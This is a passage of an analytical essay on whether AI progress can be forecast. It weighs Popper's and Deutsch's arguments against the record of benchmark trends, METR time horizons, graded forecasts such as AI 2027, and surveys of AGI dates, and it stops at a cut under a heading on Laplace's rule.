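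Popper's followers could fairly object that Farmer and Lafond chose technologies by using each one's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster living through that record could not have done. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear power, which got more expensive. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Someone choosing promising technologies in 1960 would probably have included it. So the results show how trends behave in technologies that turned out to improve, but a forecaster also has to judge whether his technology will be one of them.

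Forecasters can try to improve on extrapolating a trend over time by extrapolating from a cause of progress instead. Wright's law, for example, relates the cost of a product to how much of it people have made so far, which implies that if production stops, the improvement should stop too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than forecasts that assumed a steady yearly decline in cost, and that the two usually erred in the same direction. Production may still matter, because the two methods give nearly the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate, and we can't use the data to distinguish them until that rate changes.

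### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the trend that AI forecasters probably cite most. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

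In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Suppose that a forecaster had taken this to mean 207 days and started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its horizon was 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 273 days later, so the forecast would have been

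60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The forecaster would have been right that horizons would grow quickly, but the forecast would have been less than half the measured value and just below the interval's lower bound.

The size of this miss depends on which tasks we use. The seven-month trend came from METR's original suite of 170 tasks, whereas the 60 and 320 minutes come from a later suite of 228. On the original suite the two models scored 56 and 289 minutes, and the same calculation gives a forecast of 140. That is still less than half of the measured value, but it lies inside the measurement's much wider interval of 110 to 1,268. METR also corrected its numbers in March 2026. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in how it fitted the curve lowered recent models'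 horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. Taking the full 20 percent off Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would leave about 256, still well above the forecast.

Going from 60 to 320 minutes in 273 days requires a doubling time of about 113 days. In January 2026 METR gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A forecast using the 89-day figure would have given about 500 minutes instead of 320. So a forecaster who extends the trend still has to choose its starting date, and the data don't determine which date is right.

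Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that a miss of this size shouldn't surprise us. They found that the faster a technology improves, the less predictable it is, and that its typical yearly shock is about three quarters of its yearly improvement. If the same relation held for time horizons, which nobody has shown, the typical error over 273 days would be a factor of about 2.3. The forecast should then have been something like 150 minutes, and probably between 65 and 340. That range would have included the measured value, but it is much less precise than a single trend line.

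The choice of a 50 percent success rate matters too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the original suite, METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 percent success rate but 27 minutes for 80 percent, about the same as for older models. Someone who used the 80 percent horizon to judge when companies could rely on AI systems without checking their work would have seen much less progress.

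By 2026 models were getting too good for METR's tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The newer suite has 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a post, criticised the wide intervals. In a reply, someone from METR agreed that it could not accurately measure Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The trend may well be continuing, but forecasters can no longer check it properly for the most capable models.

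### An index that kept rising and a test that jumped

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tries to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so harder benchmarks can replace old ones on which the best models get nearly everything right. A score on this scale doesn't correspond to any particular ability.

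Epoch scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, puts the recent rate of growth at about 15 points a year. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score at that rate gives 166 for September 2026, one point below Epoch's score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month.

But Epoch also found that the index had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from GPT-4 would have expected a score in the low 150s by September 2026, but the best models reached that score about a year earlier. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning. If that was the cause, a discovery changed the slope, and the forecaster would have needed to foresee it, or at least something of that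 size.

Progress on a single benchmark can be much less regular. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

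In March nobody had a trend to extend, because every score was close to zero. In July a forecaster could have drawn a curve through two points. A straight line gives about 40 percent for early September. Steady exponential growth gives more than 100 percent, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve that levels off near 100 gives about 65 percent, which is close to the actual score. All three curves fit the two points equally well, so the forecaster would have needed some other reason to choose the right one.

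The score also depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another setup that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of the game. A forecaster who had judged the model's ability perfectly could still have been wrong about the score by about 37 points.

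### What would break these trends

The growth of computing power depends mostly on money, chips and electricity. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run would have to spend about $1 trillion eight years later. Computing power could keep growing at the same pace only if investors expected enormous returns or if computing became much cheaper. Scaling laws also assume a supply of new text, and Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate artificial text or train on something else, but how well that works depends on their methods.

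METR's trend depends on a more specific condition. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning seems to be that a company can easily increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold when that takes up a hundredth of the budget, but not when it takes up half. The prediction may be wrong, but it does not treat the trend as absolute, because it explains what the growth depends on and roughly when that condition will stop holding.

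Forecasters who think less about conditions can be wrong in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee says her forecasts for the end of 2026 looked much too conservative a month after she made them. Extending the 2019–2025 trend to that date would have suggested a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours.

Popper anticipated one difficulty with listing the conditions behind a trend, noting in a parenthesis that they "may sometimes be trends" themselves. Time horizons depend on computing power, which depends on investment, which depends partly on investors' belief that AI will keep improving. A forecaster who explains one trend by another has learned something, but the second trend might also change.

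Extrapolating nearly all of these trends also assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements at something like the recent rate, which nobody can check in advance. Critical rationalists can object that this is itself a forecast of the growth of knowledge. The forecaster can answer that he is assuming how fast improvements will come, not what they will be, and that the costs of dozens of technologies have fallen fairly steadily without anyone foreseeing the inventions responsible. This answer seems right as long as many different improvements could keep the trend going. But if progress comes to depend on one missing idea, as Deutsch and Larson think it does for AGI, the past rate is a poor guide to when someone will have that idea. We can't tell from the trends whether Deutsch and Larson are right, because benchmark scores could keep rising for years either way.

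Someone who extends a trend, states its conditions and has some reason to think they will last is not making the error Popper described. But the extrapolation is useful only over fairly short periods. Masrani objects only to extrapolating trends "arbitrarily far", and AI trends reach that point quite soon. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon at the end of 2030 of about two years of one person's full-time work, while a doubling time of 89 days gives more than five thousand years.

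## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Researchers have been scoring AI forecasts since 2021, so we can check whether forecasters have skill, at least for forecasts a few years ahead. A forecaster has skill if he does better than a rule that takes no insight, such as guessing, assuming that nothing will change or extending the recent trend. If nobody could foresee anything about AI progress, forecasters would have no skill. Popper made a weaker claim, but Masrani calls even a fifty-year forecast of AGI nonsensical, and nonsensical forecasts shouldn't do better than guessing.

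### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3 percent. They also expected 57.1 percent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the result was about 68 percent. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both scores were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

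Even Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave only about one chance in four that the MATH score would be higher than 50.3 percent by 2026. Steinhardt had paid them about $2,500 for this forecast. He had himself thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too aggressive.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published it on the very day the forecasts fell due. Before that the record was about 7 percent. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too *high*, and people might have concluded that forecasters expect too much of AI. So a forecaster can be roughly right or badly wrong about a score because of when one team publishes one paper. (The forecasters still deserved their bad grade, since they would have been far too low on every later day.)

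Forecasts made a year later were much better. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022 and compared them with the results in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH score had risen to 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. However, this comparison covers only two questions, and the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

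There is more evidence from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

| What people forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
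| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30. The forecasters showed skill, although the direction was easy to guess, since almost nobody expected scores to stay the same.

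They may also have been less wrong about SWE-bench than the table suggests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which found that at least 59 percent of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly would then fail about 82 of them and score about 84 percent. If so, a forecast of 88 percent was too high partly because of the faulty tests rather than the models' limits.

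Some experts still underestimate how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions). In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

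The apparent error of about five years is based on a hard set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had solved one problem each, and the earlier models had together solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14 percent was in effect a forecast of two problems. The experts were too cautious, but a jump of four problems is weak evidence of how far they were off.

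The panel's forecasts of time horizons show the same tendency. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task the best model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3.1 hours.

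Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every seven months, so the experts' forecast roughly matched an extension of METR's older, slower trend. Nobody can give the forecast a final score until the year is over, but it left very little room for further progress.

Most of these errors, but not all, are in the same direction. In Steinhardt's contest, models improved more slowly than forecast at recognising pictures altered to fool them. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective* quotes an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, which gave weak evidence that people had expected *more* progress than occurred. Forecasters could simply adjust for errors that were always in one direction, but because there are exceptions, they would have to be fairly sure that the next question isn't one of them.

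### Questions several years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament about threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions.

One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and the AI experts 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* combines this question with forecasts on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent and the experts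 24.6 percent.

Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about other technologies too, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts in the field $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may just expect more of it, which helps their record when the technology does well, so the experts' record on AI may not mean they understand it better. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

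Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant didn't beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and carbon capture, and many were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. It doesn't show that extending a trend would have worked for the olympiad, where there was no obvious trend to extend.

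A 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra may be the most useful long-range example for Popper's argument. She estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, using three main inputs: how much they would spend, how much computing power a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power required. The blogger Scott Alexander later compared these inputs with the actual figures, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but that she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when they had actually improved by about 200 percent a year.

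Compounded over five years, an improvement of 30 percent a year makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient, while 200 percent a year makes them 243 times as efficient. Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, the input that depends most directly on new ideas, as Popper would have expected. It was also the input she had said she was least sure of. But her error was about the *rate* of discovery, and Alexander traces it to a paper about an older and easier task, on which progress had already slowed. With better data, she might have estimated the rate much more accurately without foreseeing any new algorithm.

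### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers to be graded, and the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025 early in 2026. For each number, the group compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress overall was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the descriptions without numbers were on schedule.

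The individual results vary a lot:

- They had predicted a SWE-bench score of 85 percent by the middle of 2025, starting from 72. The best model got 74.5.
- They had predicted yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- They had predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
- They had put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They now think the lead is at most two months.

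If everything continued at 65 percent of the forecast pace, the events the story sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The authors graded their own work, and the grade depends on their choice of method. They averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they rejected this because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which seems sensible. The time-horizon result depends even more on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's measurements were moving at 104 percent of the pace in the model behind the story, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the authors' published graph. The figures differ because the graph contained an error.

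*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded it again in August 2026 and arrived at 70 to 90 percent, with a single estimate of about 75 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the new count dropped the old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which was the bad SWE-bench miss. But it also dropped predictions about computing power in late 2025, and most of the computing predictions had been on schedule, so it's not clear that the change raised the figure overall.

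The forecasters behind AI 2027 are fairly frank about their mistakes. In their scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they say they would probably have heard if this had happened. They say their biggest error was predicting that public concern about AI would grow, since the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from September 2025, judged that the world was about a month behind the *AI 2027* scenario and that its early predictions had been "substantially vindicated". A commenter replied that *AI 2027* had come out only in April, so being a month late on a forecast for August meant that progress was 20 to 25 percent slower than forecast. That is close to the authors' later figure.

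It's harder to say how much skill the grade shows. Nobody seems to have compared *AI 2027*'s predictions with a simple extension of the trends of early 2025. Some of its descriptions were also already true when it came out, as its authors admit about a passage on how companies train their models. A pace of 75 percent is meaningful only if events are following the same course as the story, but more slowly. That is a reasonable way to look at revenue, but the pace so far doesn't show whether AI systems will take over AI research or become superintelligent, because the predicted dates for those parts of the story haven't arrived.

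Other grades have the same weakness. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AGI was likely by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by an outside grader, counts three of his major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fade. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, three misses and five partial successes among ten forecasts for the past year, and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial successes because the forecasters grade themselves. Since these make up half the results, a generous grader and a strict one could disagree about whether the forecasters have any skill.

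### Dates for AGI

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but we can track how the forecast dates have moved. In 2020 the typical forecaster on Metaculus thought the first general AI system was about fifty years away. The site's definition is demanding and a little odd, since it requires the system to assemble a model car, among other things. By early 2025 the median date had fallen to about 2031. In July 2026 it was October 2032, so the median forecast has stayed roughly six years away for about a year and a half.

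Metaculus has a separate question about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests. In the spring of 2022, after a run of impressive models, the median forecast for when one will arrive fell from the 2040s to about 2028. It fell to about 2026 the following year, but by July 2026 it had moved back to August 2028.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. In 2016, the combined answers of 352 researchers gave a 50 percent chance by 2061. That date was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part.

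The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* fully. That date moved from about 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, and then to 2116 in 2023. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks, yet the researchers put the dates for tasks and occupations about seventy years apart. They can't have had a settled view of when either would happen, so it would be a mistake to rely much on either date.

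The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts in both directions within a much shorter time. Its dates got later during 2025. Then, in three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August the team's dates were slightly earlier again.

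Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way their own dates will move. If they could, they should have moved them already. A fall from fifty years to six in about five years therefore suggests that many people on Metaculus were ignoring something in 2020 or are overreacting now. We can't tell which until AGI arrives or fails to arrive.

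Forecasts made at the same time also differ widely between groups. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median year, if that happens, was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Part of the gap with Metaculus comes from the institute's definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

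### Predicting research results

Some researchers have tried to predict science directly, which is closer to what Popper said nobody could do. In *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction* (2023), the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network from more than 100,000 AI papers. Each of its roughly 64,000 nodes is a concept, and two concepts are linked if some paper mentions both in its title or abstract. They gave programs the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 and had them predict which unlinked pairs would be linked by 2021.

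The team measured how often a program gave a higher score to a pair that later became linked than to a pair that didn't. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best programs got above 90 percent on many of the tests, and they mostly used hand-picked features of the network, such as how many links each concept already had. But the vast majority of pairs never become linked, so even a program that does well on this measure can list many pairs that nobody goes on to study.

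More importantly for Popper's argument, the programs could only link concepts already in the network. They could predict that people would combine two known ideas, as with Verne's flying machine, but not that people would come up with a concept nobody had yet named. A link also shows only that somebody wrote about two concepts together, not that the combination led to anything.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether people and language models can predict which research ideas will work. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had scored better in experiments. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's training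 data ended. The model chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

In a comparison on language research, 25 human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time and the trained system 64.4 percent. OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for the task, did no better than guessing on the full test.

The system might have learned to recognise which idea was a paper's own proposal, since researchers mostly publish methods that beat the alternatives. Wen and colleagues checked for superficial clues of this kind and also tested the system on unpublished ideas, where it was right 63.6 percent of the time. That result is modest, but hard to explain as an effect of what gets published.

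In this experiment, somebody had already written both ideas down. The system had to judge whether they would work, like a physicist in 1964 judging whether the Higgs boson exists. So the result doesn't contradict Popper's informal argument, but it shows that research outcomes can be partly predictable even when experts in the field can't predict them. The experts' score is also a reason to doubt researchers' intuitions about which methods will lead to AGI.

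Steinhardt came closer to forecasting the content of progress. In July 2022 he listed the improvements he thought might raise the MATH score over the next year, with a guess at how much each would add. When he checked the list, he found that most of the improvements had happened, though he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more text. But everything on the list extended something researchers were already doing.

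### What forecasters have got right

Forecasters' records differ depending on whether they were predicting the content, occurrence, date or effects of discoveries. Nobody in these contests forecast the content of a radically new idea, and hardly anyone apart from Steinhardt tried to say what the improvements would be. People and programs have done better than chance at predicting which known ideas researchers will combine and which will work.

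Forecasters have done well at predicting that AI systems' scores would improve. They have also shown some skill at predicting when, mostly about a year ahead. Their forecasts several years ahead have often been badly wrong, and extending a trend would frequently have done as well. This record fits the view that discoveries limit how far ahead people can forecast AI, but not the view that discoveries make forecasting it impossible.

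Forecasts of AI's effects have a mixed record. The forecasters who predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

Some forecasts can be checked soon. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 (described in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

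Forecasts of catastrophe will be much harder to score, and a good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't seem to help us decide whose to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found almost no correlation. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 forecast that year's progress about as well as people who expected this to happen later.

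## Can a discovery that nobody can describe be given a probability?

Forecasters accused of prophecy often reply that they give only probabilities. Someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036 doesn't claim to know whether it will. Popper doesn't mention probability in any of his five statements, so they don't rebut this reply.

Deutsch writes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when the creation of new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. Zender, in *The Unknowable Future*, pairs this with the point that people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, which is different from considering them unlikely. Even a careful forecaster who divided 100 percent among the outcomes he could imagine would have left both out.

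### Russian roulette

Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver knows what can happen and how. Spinning the cylinder makes each chamber about equally likely to stop under the hammer, so the chance of death is one in six. According to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, an online discussion of a talk he gave in Oxford in 2011, Deutsch argued that the future of civilisation is different because we don't know the possible outcomes, the steps that would lead to them, or the options people will have along the way.

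Ord later used Russian roulette for the opposite purpose, comparing it to his one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe. When Walker asked whether we should use such estimates to set priorities, Deutsch said "absolutely not".

Deutsch makes an exception where a good explanation supplies the probability. Astronomers can calculate how likely an object from the asteroid belt is to strike the Earth within a thousand years, but he thinks nobody can estimate the chance for an object from the Oort cloud, a distant region of comets. Card players can use probability because shuffling is part of the explanation of the game. He says the mathematicians who first worked out the theory for such games would never have used it to estimate the chance of an undiscovered continent.

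One commenter on the Oxford talk objected that dice and revolvers have no special quality that people lack, and that we use probability whenever our information is incomplete. The one-in-six chance reflects ignorance too, since anyone who saw where the cylinder stopped would know whether the gun would fire. Deutsch considers this view a terrible mistake and holds that a probability describes the pack of cards, not how we think about it. His examples do show one difference between revolvers and civilisation. If thousands of people played Russian roulette, about a sixth of them would die, and the spinning of the cylinder explains why, but nobody can point to a similar process in the history of civilisation.

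Deutsch's denial seems too strong. Life insurers estimate the chance that a 40-year-old will live to 80, although future medical discoveries will affect it. British actuaries underestimated for decades how fast death rates among old people would fall, so new knowledge did make their estimates less accurate, but they were still much better than nothing. Deutsch could answer that new knowledge didn't affect these figures "significantly". He would then need a way to tell in advance which events it will affect significantly, and he says nobody can know this.

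Deutsch also claims that attempts to predict the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes. Commenters replied that a forecaster who knows which way his estimates lean should adjust them until he can no longer tell. This seems right, and it is a problem for Deutsch. If estimates of disaster tend to be too high, lower ones would be more accurate, so there must be something for them to be accurate about.

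### Masrani's row of balls

Masrani gives a more mathematical objection in *Against longtermism*, the 2020 essay that began his dispute with longtermists. He argues that the set of possible futures is infinite, because we can add to any list a future in which somebody shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on. He then imagines an infinite row of alternating white and black balls, where the black ones are futures in which some catastrophe destroys humanity. Half the balls seem to be black. But neither colour runs out, so we can rearrange the same balls to put two black ones after each white one, and now two thirds seem to be black. Counting futures therefore gives no probability of extinction.

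Mathematicians handle infinite sets with a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each part of the set. For example, we could give the first ball a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. If the first ball is white, the black balls get

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

and rearranging the row makes no difference as long as each ball keeps its own probability. When readers pointed out that such measures exist, Masrani agreed and said the trouble was how to choose one. Someone who started with a black ball would get 2/3 instead of 1/3. Without data, he says, nothing shows that one choice is better than the other.

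Masrani's main complaint is about missing data, and it would be just as serious if the number of possible futures were finite. Even if there were only two, one in which AGI arrives by 2036 and one in which it doesn't, we could still give the first any probability from 0 to 1.

He illustrates the complaint with a calculation from Greaves and MacAskill's paper. They suppose that $1 billion could reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percent and that a quadrillion people are still to come. A gift of $10,000, which is a hundred-thousandth of the billion, would then save on average

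10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 100,000 lives

The same gift to a malaria charity saves about three lives. Masrani objects that researchers carefully measured the malaria figure, whereas Greaves and MacAskill made the other one up. They did introduce their numbers with the word "suppose", but his objection seems fair because nobody knows how to check whether the right figure is 0.001 percent or a thousandth of that.

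Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many longtermists discuss these questions, thought Masrani's argument would also rule out ordinary probabilities. There are infinitely many ways to roll a die, they argued, since somebody could shout any number while it is in the air, yet we can sensibly give each face a probability of 1/6. Masrani replies in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that we choose 1/6 because it is useful, and that we might choose differently for a die dropped in sand. He thinks people may assume whatever probabilities they like but must defend them with data or a physical theory.

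He also attacks the Bayesian demand that we assign a probability to everything, using the Pasadena game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The average payoff is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, and reordering the terms can make this series add up to anything. So anyone who sees even a tiny chance of playing the game after ordering a pizza can't calculate the expected value of ordering it. That's a serious puzzle for people who compare expected values, but it arises from the unlimited payoffs. The chance that the first head comes on the third toss is still 1/8, and a forecaster can give a probability of AGI by 2036 without mentioning payoffs.

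### The coin flip

A reader of Masrani's essay replied that predicting future knowledge is easy using probabilities. If he flips a coin now, there is a 50 percent chance that in a minute he will know it landed heads. Masrani answered that this predicts only that the reader will know something, not what he will know. He compared it to saying that physicists will one day have a theory that unifies quantum mechanics and general relativity, which is very different from describing the theory.

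The reply to Masrani was that anyone who gives odds does more than predict that we will learn the result. Suppose one coin is fair and another is bent so that it lands heads 90 percent of the time. With either coin, we can be sure that we'll know the result in a minute, so the difference between 50 and 90 percent must be about which result we are likely to learn.

This seems correct, but it helps the forecaster little, because we can't describe the theory that will unify physics in advance the way we can describe both results of a coin flip. Masrani's own example is more helpful to his opponents. If it makes sense to say that physicists will have such a theory one day, it also makes sense to ask how likely they are to have it by 2050. We can understand that question without knowing the theory, though we may have no good answer to it.

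### Odds without a description

A Bayesian can deal with Deutsch's unknown outcomes in the same way, by using a shorter list. "Somebody builds AGI by the end of 2036" and "nobody does" together cover every possible future, including those that nobody can imagine. The forecaster has to say what would count as AGI, but not how it would work.

One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's talk describes a way to get a probability from anyone. Suppose you have to bet on whether AGI arrives by 2036, and you may choose your side. You win $9 if you choose yes and are right, and $1 if you choose no and are right. You should choose yes if you think the chance is above 10 percent, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. By changing the payoffs, I could find the point at which you switch sides, and that is your probability. (People often credit this idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, but Walker traced it back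 to Kant after reading a footnote by Popper.)

The bet shows that people can produce a number for any event they understand, but it doesn't show that the number is useful as a forecast, since an astrologer would also switch sides at some point.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, cites a better example of informative odds on discoveries. AI Impacts looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. This probability comes from data, even though resolving a conjecture depends entirely on new knowledge. Nobody could have used it to tell how close Wiles was to his proof. But if conjectures keep being resolved at that rate, someone who follows 170 of them can expect mathematicians to settle about one a year, without knowing how any of the proofs will work.

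### Laplace's rule

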